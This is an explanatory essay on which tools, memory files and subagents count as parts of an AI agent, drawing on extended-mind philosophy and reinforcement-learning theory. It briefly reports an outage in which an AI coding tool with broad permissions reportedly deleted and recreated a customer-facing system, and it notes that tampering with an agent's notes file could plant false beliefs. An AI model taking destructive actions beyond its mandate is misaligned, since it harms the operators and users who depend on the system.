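# Where an AI agent's boundary ends: when tools, memory stores and subsystems count as part of the agent

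## What is being asked, and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, in pursuit of a goal. Most agents now in use combine a large language model with ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions its output specifies. They also use files, databases, search engines and sometimes other agents. Some of these are plausibly part of the agent, much as memory is part of a person, while others seem more like a library that a person visits. An agent's boundary separates the components that are part of the agent from its environment, which is everything else the agent observes and acts on. There is no standard method for drawing this boundary, and people who build agents draw it in different places.

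### A coding agent at work

Take a company whose programmers maintain its billing software with a coding agent, an agent that can read and write files and run programs. Its model is a trained neural network whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. Its harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software that runs the model: it supplies the standing instructions, runs the loop, handles tools and memory, and applies the rules for stopping and retrying. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the model usually runs on a provider's server while the harness runs on a different machine. Five further components matter here:

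- (a) a context window, the text that the model can process at one step;
- (b) a notes file, which the agent writes and rereads in later sessions;
- (c) a database of company documents, which the agent can read but not change;
- (d) web search;
- (e) a subagent, which is another agent that the main one starts and directs to do a side task.

The notes file and the database are external stores, which hold records outside the model's weights and context window that the agent can read later. Web search is a tool, meaning a function outside the model that the model can call. The agent also uses tools to reach the database and the subagent.

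Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that invoices issued on 29 February show the wrong due date. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the programmer's request. It may add notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes index at the start of every session, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. In this example, one line of the index might be a reminder that the invoice tests need a particular setting.

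The model turns the prompt into either a message to the programmer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. The harness, not the model, runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Codex sends the full history with every request. Between the first step and the fortieth, the prompt changes but the model's weights stay the same.

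In this way the agent looks up the payment terms in the company database and finds the manual of a date-handling library on the web. It also starts a subagent to list every place in the code that computes a due date. The subagent works in its own context window and may make dozens of tool calls, but the main window receives only a closing summary. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests, records in its notes file where the leap-year rule is, and ends its turn with a message. If the main window had filled up, the harness would have replaced the earlier text with a summary, possibly losing details.

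Which of (a) to (e) are *constituents* (parts of the agent), and which are *resources* (things outside the agent that it uses)?

### What depends on the answer

Where the boundary falls affects what a test score measures. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a programming benchmark on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, so the difference is between one success and six and the exact ratio means little, but neither score measures the model alone. The billing agent's notes, which are one layer further out than the harness, raise the same difficulty. The agent might score low if the company tested it on a clean machine, without its six months of notes. If the notes are a constituent of the agent, the company has tested an incomplete agent, but if they are a resource, it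 has tested the whole agent in poorer surroundings and the low score is fair.

Where the boundary is drawn also affects what gets blamed for an error. In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by an AI coding tool that had an operator's permissions and no mandatory human review. Amazon disputed the report. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. Both accounts involve permissions that were too broad, but they disagree about whose fault that was. Gertler and colleagues list permission rules among the eight components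 of a harness, which would make a bad permission setting a defect in the agent. In Amazon's account, it is a mistake people made in configuring a tool's access. People set the permissions either way, so the boundary does not settle who is liable, but it does affect whether an investigator records a failure of the agent or of its surroundings.

The subagent makes this harder. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law must answer "Which AI Did It?" before it can hold anyone accountable for harm by an AI. They point out that a "single" agent is often several running copies based on several models. If the billing agent's subagent deletes a table of invoices, there may have been one actor or two.

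The company often replaces the model, which raises the question of what survives the change. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, ask whether the agent has then migrated or died, and answer that it has migrated. They count its recorded identity, its memory and its own code as parts of the agent, and treat the model and the harness as replaceable machinery. On this view, the notes file is more securely part of the agent than the model is.

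But copying the notes across does not guarantee that they will work. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models each compress 48 invented histories into notes, then answer questions from both sets. A model reading the other's notes scored 9.91 percentage points higher than one reading its own in one direction of the swap, and 13.28 points lower in the other. This may be partly because one model took better notes. In a preliminary check, its notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence, against 64.5% for the other's. Averaged over both directions, the penalty for inheriting notes did not clear the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had fixed in advance. The swap made little difference when facts were stored as records in a fixed format. How well a memory survives a change of model therefore depends a good deal on its format and on which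 model wrote it.

### Ownership, causation and membership

People often confuse three questions about a component: who owns it, whether it affects what the agent does, and whether it is part of the agent.

Ownership is a poor guide to what belongs to an agent. The sample tool list that Bolin gives for Codex includes a command-line tool that ships with the program, a web search that OpenAI's servers provide, and a weather forecast from software that the user has installed. These tools have different owners but do the same kind of job in the loop. The billing company probably rents its model, so if an agent could contain only what its operator owns, this agent would have no model. Physical location is also a poor guide, because the notes file may sit on the same disk as the billing code, which the agent is there to work on.

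Causal involvement is too broad a test, though it looks more promising. An agent's behaviour depends on the power grid, network cables, the factory that made the chips and the programmer's keyboard. If every cause of that behaviour were part of the agent, the boundary would enclose much of the industrial world and would no longer separate the agent from its surroundings. Zhao and Zhao also distinguish between causing an agent's behaviour and being part of the agent when they call the model and harness "causally important" but leave them outside the persistent agent.

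A usable test for what counts as part of the agent needs more than influence on particular actions, and the proposals differ over what to add. Counting only causes that affect which action the agent takes, and not those that just keep it running, excludes the power grid, which has almost no bearing on which line of code the agent edits. But it doesn't exclude the web page with the library manual, which may determine exactly which line the agent writes. Few people would call that page part of the agent.

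### Three families of test

Some tests look at *control*, meaning what sets a component's state and what the component governs. The billing agent controls what goes into its notes file and when its subagent starts, but not the company database or the web.

Others use *prediction*, and count a component as part of the agent if leaving it out makes forecasts of the agent's behaviour worse, even for an observer who knows the state of everything else in the agent. The company database fails a control test because the agent cannot write to it, but it could pass this one because the payment terms stored there affect the edit. The *effective agent* for some behaviour is the set of components that one must treat as a single unit to predict and explain that behaviour. It may be larger or smaller than the product a company sells under one name.

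The remaining family of tests uses *perturbation*, which means deliberately changing one component to see what else changes. For example, an experimenter might delete the notes file or add a false line to it, then watch what the agent does.

Prediction tests usually rely on *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. If a friend watches the toss and writes the result on a slip of paper without error, reading the slip removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and slip is one bit. If the friend writes the wrong face 11% of the time, it falls to about half a bit. If the friend never looks at the coin, it is zero. In symbols, with H for uncertainty in bits,

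I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once you know Y.

*Conditional mutual information* is what Y tells you about X when you already know a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

If the careful friend has a photocopy of the slip, the original adds zero bits for anyone who has read the photocopy, although it is just as accurate as before. Prior knowledge can also increase the information something adds. When you toss two coins separately, seeing one gives you no information about the other. But if someone has told you whether they match, seeing one lets you work out the other, which is one bit of information.

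The reasoning in the photocopy case also applies to the notes file. With the model and its settings fixed, the model's next output depends only on the text in the context window and on chance. The notes can affect that output only through the window, so they add no information once the window is known, and someone predicting a single step could leave them out. But over a week of sessions that each start with a fresh window, the notes may be the main connection between Monday's work and Friday's. Whether something counts as part of the agent can therefore depend on the length of time over which one predicts.

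Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show what causes what, but perturbation can. If someone turns the coin over before the friend looks, the slip changes, but rewriting the slip does not change the coin. Experiments on language-model agents need an extra precaution. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs, and the experimenter has to know how much the agent varies without any perturbation.

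Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona description, memories and standing rules, and ran each through 96 workplace scenarios, most of which pressured the agent to break a rule. Then they ran everything again in fresh sessions. Repeating the runs with the same model changed the rate of rule-following by less than one percentage point. Switching models changed it by 3.3 points for one pair of models, 2.5 for another and 0.7 for the third. The 0.7-point difference is no more than chance would produce, and the 2.5-point difference is uncertain because its margin of error extends almost to zero.

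They also perturbed the external store by removing the persona and memories. One model's rule-following dropped by 5.8 points, while the other two showed no measurable change. Judged by this perturbation and this one behaviour, the file mattered to only one of the three agents, so whether a memory file is a constituent or a resource should be decided case by case.

### Where practitioners draw the line

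Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, gives the popular formula "Agent = Model + Harness" but concedes that many of the terms have no accepted definition. The formula leaves open what the harness includes. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, count memory records and generated files as part of the harness, so the billing agent's notes are part of the agent. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, assigns local files and running processes to the environment, which puts the notes outside the agent. Gertler and colleagues exclude the code that an agent is working on but admit that the boundary is "not always sharp", partly because developers train models together with particular harnesses.

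Even within Anthropic, "harness" has two meanings. The Claude Code glossary includes the execution environment, where the agent's commands run, in the harness. In the company's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness is only the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls, and the execution environment and session log are separate parts. The engineers used the narrower meaning because they wanted to be able to replace any of these parts after a failure without losing the others.

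The blog post *Where Does the Harness End?* raises the awkward cases, such as a version-control program that the agent calls or a plain text file of instructions. The author points out that if an agent fails because nobody installed a video converter, the harness engineer is at fault only if the harness includes the choice of installed programs. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) accept that the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. They take that lesson from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose best-known example is Otto, a man who relies on a notebook as his memory. Zhou and colleagues do not commit to the stronger claim that such a notebook is literally part of a mind.

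## Philosophical arguments: when a notebook is part of a mind

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the stronger claim that a notebook can literally be part of a mind. The paper is about people and their beliefs, but the billing agent's notes file raises a closely similar problem, which is how to tell whether a record outside the head is part of the thinker or just something the thinker uses.

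### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks there.

Almost everyone would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, since most of a person's beliefs sit unused in memory at any moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. They also describe a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the difference between their notebooks explains why he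 and Otto go to different places.

An obvious objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum after looking. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that one could also say Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and then consulted her memory. Nobody describes Inga that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark thinks the same is true of Otto as long as he uses the notebook as unthinkingly as she uses her memory. If Otto often wondered whether the notebook was right, he would have beliefs about the notebook, and the two-step explanation would fit him.

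The example rests on the *parity principle*: if something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant did the same rotation, that rotation would count as thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude rotation done with the button.

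A language-model agent has no skull, so anyone who applies the principle must first decide what corresponds to the head. The natural choice is the model with its context window. Suppose the billing agent's session never ended and its reminder about the test setting stayed in the window for months. The agent would then remember the reminder, so by parity the same line in the notes file is a memory too. But the same reasoning makes the company database part of the agent, because the model would know the payment terms if they had been in its training data. Parity only rules out excluding something because of its location, and without a further condition, far too much would count as part of the agent.

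Treating inside and outside equally can also shrink the agent. Clark and Chalmers mention that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed treating a person's own memory as an external resource that the real inner processes work on. They grant that this treats inside and outside equally, but suspect that most people would find the resulting mind too small. On Simon's view, the billing agent would be little more than its model. Zhao and Zhao's view is almost the reverse, since it counts the memory as part of the agent and treats the model as replaceable.

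### The four conditions

To keep the mind from spreading everywhere, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case.

The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it contains relevant information. This condition excludes a guidebook that a tourist opens once. It also counts against a diary whose owner often answers "I don't know" without looking.

Otto can get at the information without difficulty. This excludes a memory that returns only after a struggle or with a psychotherapist's help, and Clark also excludes a book in his home library. Access need not be perfect or especially fast. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. Lucy, an imagined friend of Inga's, has a poor connection between her memory and the rest of her brain, but she still believes what she can readily recall.

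Otto automatically endorses what he reads, meaning he accepts it without checking. Clark thinks this requirement excludes Google on a mobile phone and, in most cases, other people, because we weigh what they tell us. An exception is a couple in which one partner remembers names for both. The billing agent's subagent fails the requirement of constant use, even if the main agent acts on its summary unchecked, because each subagent exists for one task.

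Finally, the entry is in the notebook because Otto consciously endorsed it earlier. This excludes a line that someone else slipped in and a page that he has not yet read. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this condition, since people may pick up beliefs subliminally. If past endorsement is unnecessary, a false line that an intruder adds to an agent's notes file could become one of the agent's beliefs as soon as the file is saved. If it is necessary, two agents with identical files could differ in what they believe because one wrote its file and the other received a copy.

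The top of the notes file satisfies constancy and access fairly well, because a harness like Claude Code's loads it at the start of every session, but endorsement is less certain. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) treat constancy and access partly as a requirement of speed, and point out that endorsement depends on the loop, not the store. A developer can write a harness that consults the store before every action and follows what it finds, or let the model decide whether to do either. The database is easy to reach, and the agent probably trusts it, but most tasks don't involve it and the agent never approved its contents beforehand. Clark and Chalmers accept that some such cases have no definite answer.

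Clark and Chalmers also extend their argument from beliefs to the agent as a whole. They argue that standing beliefs are part of who a person is, so if some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook, Otto himself is a system made up of the organism and the notebook. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny either that Otto has those beliefs or that a person's standing beliefs are part of the person.

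### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that a mind could extend beyond the head but deny that human minds do. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they jokingly ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to conclude that an object is part of a person's mind because the person interacts closely with it.

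They also argue that if carrying a thing everywhere, using it a lot and trusting it completely made it part of your memory, then a rock could be part of your memory. This example is weak, because a rock holds no entries to look up or accept. Their other example is better, because the neurons that drive a muscle are connected to it about as closely and dependably as possible, yet they are not part of the muscle, just as their release of chemical signals is not part of its contraction.

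Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a mind depends on its nature. They want a *mark of the cognitive*, a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose two requirements. First, a cognitive process must involve content that is not derived from convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Second, the process must have the right kind of causal mechanism. Human memory follows regularities, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list, that notebooks do not share. Tools also differ so much that Adams and Aizawa doubt any science could cover brains together with string, cameras and DVD players. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of the cognitive.

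In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies with his own joke, in which a single cell in a monkey's visual cortex thinks it sees a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, yet the cell is plainly part of what the monkey sees with, so parts of a thinker do not have to think. Clark asks when something becomes part of a thinking system, and his answer depends on functional role. The information must be ready to guide reasoning and action as a belief does. The neurons and the muscle pose no problem for this view, since nobody claims that the neurons do the contracting.

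Clark adds that even if some things are by nature fit to be parts of a mind, only some kind of coupling can determine which mind they belong to. In software, for example, thousands of agents may call the same model on the same provider's servers, and inspecting the model would not reveal which of them it belongs to.

Clark answers the demand for non-derived content by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages and read them later. The stored words get their meaning from convention, but it would be odd to deny that they are part of the Martians' memory. So part of a cognitive system may hold only conventional symbols, provided that the system also has states whose meaning doesn't derive from convention. This seems right, and it removes the main obstacle to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. But it leaves open how much of a belief's role a record must play. In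 *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they think the accusation hides a real problem about when cognition spreads across a coupled system. They propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents.

The mark of the cognitive is hard to apply to the billing agent. If none of a language model's internal states has non-derived content, then nothing in the agent is cognitive, and the criterion can't distinguish between its parts. The requirement about causal processes separates text from weights more sharply than it separates the notes file from the context window. Otto's handwriting is nothing like his neurons, but the file and the window both hold text, and the model processes a line from the file exactly as it processes any other line in the window. Khan and Lipizzi avoid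 the dispute by conceding that no measurement of coupling can show that a store is part of a cognitive process. They claim only that a store can fill the role that engineers already give the context window.

Clark also answers two critics. Keith Butler argues that the notebook may inform a choice, but the brain has the final say, so the notebook is not part of the mind. Clark replies that the same test, applied inside the head, might reduce the mind to the frontal lobes and would exclude a person's long-term memory, which makes no final decisions either. Kim Sterelny objects that other people can tamper with a notebook because it lies in a shared world, so people have reason to check what they read there in a way that they do not check their own memories. Clark accepts the danger but says that people leave much of what they perceive unchecked, and that when they treat a notebook this way,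 there is a case for counting it as part of the mind. This is awkward for the notes file, because the less the agent checks its notes, the stronger the case for counting them as part of the agent, and the easier it is for someone to mislead the agent by editing them.

### Rupert's persisting system

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, starts from the success of ordinary psychology. Researchers find stable patterns when they study the same people with different materials and under different conditions, and Rupert takes the best explanation to be at least one integrated cognitive system inside the skin. A theory of extended minds must still describe that system, the tools and how they interact. Treating the inner system and the tools as one larger cognitive system explains nothing more, unless the tools are as well integrated with the inner parts as those parts are with each other.

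Rupert therefore needs a standard of integration that takes no account of location. His idea is that intelligence is flexible because many mechanisms work together in changing combinations, so a cognitive system consists of the mechanisms that often contribute together across many kinds of task. The measure runs as follows:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to the subject's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible group of two or more.
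2. For each kind of behaviour, divide each group into two sides in every possible way, and find the probability that one side contributes given that the whole of the other side does.
3. Rank these probabilities and keep those above the natural gap between high and low.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears among the entries that remain, and look for a gap in those counts. The mechanisms above it form the cognitive system.

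Rupert works through the case of a person avoiding obstacles, with four mechanisms: one detects edges, one judges distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one judges shape from shading, and one controls movement. There are six pairs with two probabilities each, four trios with six each, and one group of four with fourteen, which makes 50 in all. In general, n mechanisms give

3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1

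probabilities for each kind of behaviour, or about 3.5 billion for 20 mechanisms. The measure is a definition of integration, and nobody could carry it out in full for a brain.

The direction of each probability matters. When shape-from-shading contributes, edge detection almost certainly does too, but when movement control contributes, shape-from-shading may not, because people can cross a familiar room in the dark. Frequency of use does not matter, so a rarely active mechanism can score highly if the others are active whenever it is. The mechanisms also do not have to affect each other, just as two people may regularly give to the same charity without having met.

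Most notebooks score badly. Someone reading a notebook is almost certainly using vision, but someone using vision is usually not reading a notebook, so at best the pair scores well in one direction. A notebook also contributes nothing to catching a ball or recognising a face. Rupert expects special-purpose tools and things used only once to be excluded for this reason. Otto's notebook is probably excluded too, though he uses it more widely than most people would. Rupert leaves open whether a smartphone that helps with many kinds of task could pass.

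A store that is always attached is harder to judge. Suppose that in 100 sessions the billing agent fixes billing bugs in 40, writes tests in 30 and writes documentation in 30. It queries the company database in 30 of the bug-fixing sessions and in no others. When the model contributes, the probability that the database also contributes is 0.75 for bug fixes and zero for tests and documentation, so the database looks like a special-purpose tool. The harness loads the notes in all 100 sessions. If loading counts as contributing, the probability that either the notes or the model contributes, given that the other does, is 1 for every kind of work, and the notes are as well integrated as the model.

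But loading may not be enough. If the notes change what the agent does in only 5 of the 40 bug-fixing sessions, the probability for that work falls to 0.125. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, removing the persona and memories measurably affected only one model out of three, which suggests that loaded material can contribute little. It is also unclear whether a text file is a mechanism. Rupert excludes light from the cognitive system, although vision depends on it, because light is a quantity and not a mechanism, and because no single photon contributes repeatedly. A notes file persists and contributes repeatedly, but it does nothing until the harness reads it. Someone who counts the file and the code that loads it as one memory mechanism will probably include the file, while someone who lists them separately may not.

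The philosopher Felipe de Brigard objected that the brain areas people use for a task shift as they age, so a record of past contributions can be out of date. Rupert responded by amending the measure to include what a mechanism would contribute if the occasion arose. When the company tests its agent on a clean machine, the notes would still count as part of the agent based on past sessions, but the agent could not use them there, so the amended measure leaves them out. Rupert also warns that the measure is unreliable for a subject with a narrow range of behaviour, which may well describe an agent that only maintains billing software. Rupert (2021) later used the same account as a theory of the cognitive self, which brings it closer to the question of what belongs to an agent.

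### A profile instead of a verdict

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, gives up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. The parity principle focuses on what notebooks and memories share, but people often use notebooks because of the differences. Biological memories blend and shift, while a written entry stays as it was. Heersmink uses eight dimensions, each a matter of degree, to describe how closely a person and an artifact work together. The dimensions apply to the relation between the two, so one database can be closely integrated with one agent and loosely with another.

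The billing agent's two stores might score like this:

| Dimension | What makes the score high | Notes file | Company database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Each side keeps changing the other | High: the agent writes, rereads and revises | Low: the agent only reads |
| Reliability | The information is there when needed | High for the part the harness loads, lower for the rest | Medium: needs a working connection and permission |
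| Durability | The relationship is long or often renewed | High: six months of sessions | Medium: a lasting connection, used for some tasks |
| Trust | The user takes the information as true | Fairly high: the agent wrote it, but others may edit it | High: the whole company relies on it |
| Procedural transparency | Use takes no deliberate attention | High for the loaded part | Low: the model must write a query |
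| Informational transparency | The content is easy to interpret | High for the model that wrote it | Medium: depends on the documents |
| Individual fit | The user has tailored the store to itself | High | Low |
| Transformation | Use changes the user's own abilities | Low: the weights stay fixed | Low, for the same reason |

The notes file scores at least as high as the database on everything except trust, so it is more closely integrated on almost any weighting. Trust has different sources in the two cases. Heersmink observes that people trust their own notes because they wrote them, and timetables because many others depend on them. Having written a record is a weaker reason to trust it when other people can change it over a network. Heersmink describes an advertisement in which a child at home adds treats to the shopping list on a parent's phone while the parent is in the shop. A notes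 file that several programmers can edit has the same weakness.

The scores can also change even if the store stays the same. Goyal and Ray's swaps of notes between models suggest that a new model might interpret the old notes more or less easily. The low scores for transformation reflect a real difference from people, whose spatial memory changes as they use a map until they no longer need it. Otto and his notebook have adapted to each other, which Heersmink, following Sterelny, calls *entrenchment*. The billing agent adapts its notes, but its model doesn't change in response.

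Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions. The philosopher Robert Clowes had suggested that trust and transparency matter most for external memory, but Heersmink answers that such a ranking would encourage people to overlook the rest. That is reasonable for research, and Heersmink and Sutton apply the same approach to people's use of information on the Web. But someone deciding whether to include the notes in a test needs a cut-off, which the profile does not supply.

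### What argument leaves to measurement

Clark and Chalmers could agree with Rupert on every fact about how Otto uses his notebook and still disagree about whether it is part of his mind. They ask whether an entry plays the role of a belief, while Rupert asks whether the notebook works with Otto's other mechanisms across most of what he does. No experiment on Otto would settle which question is the right one, because the choice depends on what one wants to explain. Someone who wants to know why the billing agent changed one line of code has reason to look for the record that guided it, while someone describing what stays the same across six months of varied work has reason to prefer Rupert's approach. Argument can still show that being stored on a disk is no reason to exclude the agent's notes, and that being connected to the harness is not enough to include them.

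Once someone has chosen a standard, the remaining disagreements are factual and easier to settle for software than for Otto. Logs record how often the agent opens its notes and in which kinds of task, but not whether the notes made any difference, so they cannot establish endorsement or contribution. Establishing those requires changing the notes and observing the effect. Some philosophers of science make this kind of intervention a test of parthood in its own right, called *mutual manipulability*, which requires that changing the part alters the whole and vice versa.

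## Theory: tests of control and intervention

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To set up a problem, a researcher has to specify the actions the agent can choose, the states it observes and the rewards it receives. Doing this separates the agent from its environment, so the field needed a rule for where to draw the boundary, and that rule is usually based on control. Other theories rely on perturbation.

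### The limit of absolute control

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. They write that the boundary represents "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

Sutton and Barto count anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot arm's controller can choose any voltage for each motor, but how far a joint then turns also depends on friction and on the weight of the object being lifted. The voltage is therefore an action, and the joint's angle is something the agent observes. The motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, although they are inside the robot, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward is also outside the agent, even if the robot's own computer calculates it, because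 it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Something the agent fully understands can still be part of its environment, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it.

Sutton and Barto allow different boundaries for different purposes. In one exercise, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning force on the tyres, or choices of where to go. The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice, they say, choosing a particular decision task determines the boundary. A complicated robot may also contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of what a lower-level one observes. The billing agent and its subagent fit this description. For the main agent, the subagent is rather like a motor, because the main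 agent chooses the instruction but not the response, so by this rule the subagent is outside the main agent.

The agent can rewrite its notes file at will, but so can the company's programmers, so the agent's control is not absolute and the file falls outside the agent. Locking everyone else out of the file would bring it inside, without changing its contents or how the agent uses it. If exclusive control were enough, the billing code would also become part of the agent in any week when nobody else was working on it. Relaxing the rule to "mostly controls" makes this worse, because the agent may have as much power over the code it is repairing as over its notes. Control over contents therefore cannot distinguish the agent's memory from something it is working on.

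Taken literally, the rule would also exclude most of what people call the agent. The model can add text to its context window, but the harness also adds text and may replace old text with a summary. The model cannot change its own weights. Only its choice of output would count as part of the agent. The rule is more useful for marking where an agent's actions end, once somebody has decided what the agent is, than for identifying the agent's parts.

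### Moving the line without changing the behaviour

If people may draw the boundary in different places, it matters which conclusions depend on their choice. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with programs that play video games. Programmers usually shrink the screen image before the program's neural network processes it. The shrinking can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the program plays the same either way, but the optimal value function changes. This function, Q*(s,a), gives the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The state is the full image if the shrinking belongs to the agent, and the small image if it belongs to the environment.

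Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and can only predict 0.5 for both.

If the agent is what blurs A and B together, the environment has two states with true values of 1 and 0. The prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each, so its mean squared error is 0.25. If the environment does the blurring, there is one state, which pays 1 half the time. Its true value is 0.5 and the prediction is perfect. A standard guarantee for this kind of learning is

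value achieved ≥ best possible value − 2√(C(ε + ε′)),

where ε′ is the mean squared error of the best available prediction, ε is the error due to limited data or imperfect fitting, and C reflects how well the data cover the possible actions. With C = 1 and ε = 0, the guarantees are

- 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 if the agent does the blurring;
- 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if the environment does.

The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases. Since no reward here is negative, a guarantee of at least −0.5 is useless. To fix this, Jiang proposes an analysis that refers to states only through the learner's predictions on data collected in the ordinary way, so its conclusions don't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

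Similarly, suppose the billing agent's harness cuts long web pages short before the model reads them, and the passage the agent needed was near the end. If the cutting belongs to the environment, the agent may have made the best possible edit given what it observed, but if it belongs to the agent, the agent threw away information it had. The edit and the number of bugs fixed in a month are the same either way. But whether the agent performs close to its best depends on the boundary, so anyone who claims that it does should state which boundary they used.

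*The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. A learner driver, for example, chooses how hard to press the pedal and observes the speed, while a practised driver more or less chooses the speed. Similarly, the billing agent may at first have to find out whether the invoice tests will run. Once it has noted the setting they need, it can treat running them as one dependable step. Sutton and Barto separate control from knowledge, but here knowledge has given the agent new control.

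### Discovering agents by experiment

Sutton and Barto leave the choice of boundary to the researcher. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents experimentally. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

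Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it reaches the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Three *object variables* describe what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how its value is determined. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese's usual location q.

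If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slips to the side it did not choose. The mouse has to be able to find out, so the experimenter must keep the change in place over many trials. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, changes an object variable but gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

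The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, and specify how to measure and set each one and its mechanism.
2. Take the variables and mechanisms in pairs. Hold everything else fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, find out what the response is for. Remove the later effects of the variable whose mechanism was changed, and check that the response remains. Then remove the effects of the responding variable, and check that the response disappears.
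4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other a goal. Decisions and goals linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule passes both checks. Getting the cheese has no later effects to remove, and if the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The arrow from the ice's slipperiness fails the first check, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. So the choice is a decision, the cheese is the goal, and the position is only a means.

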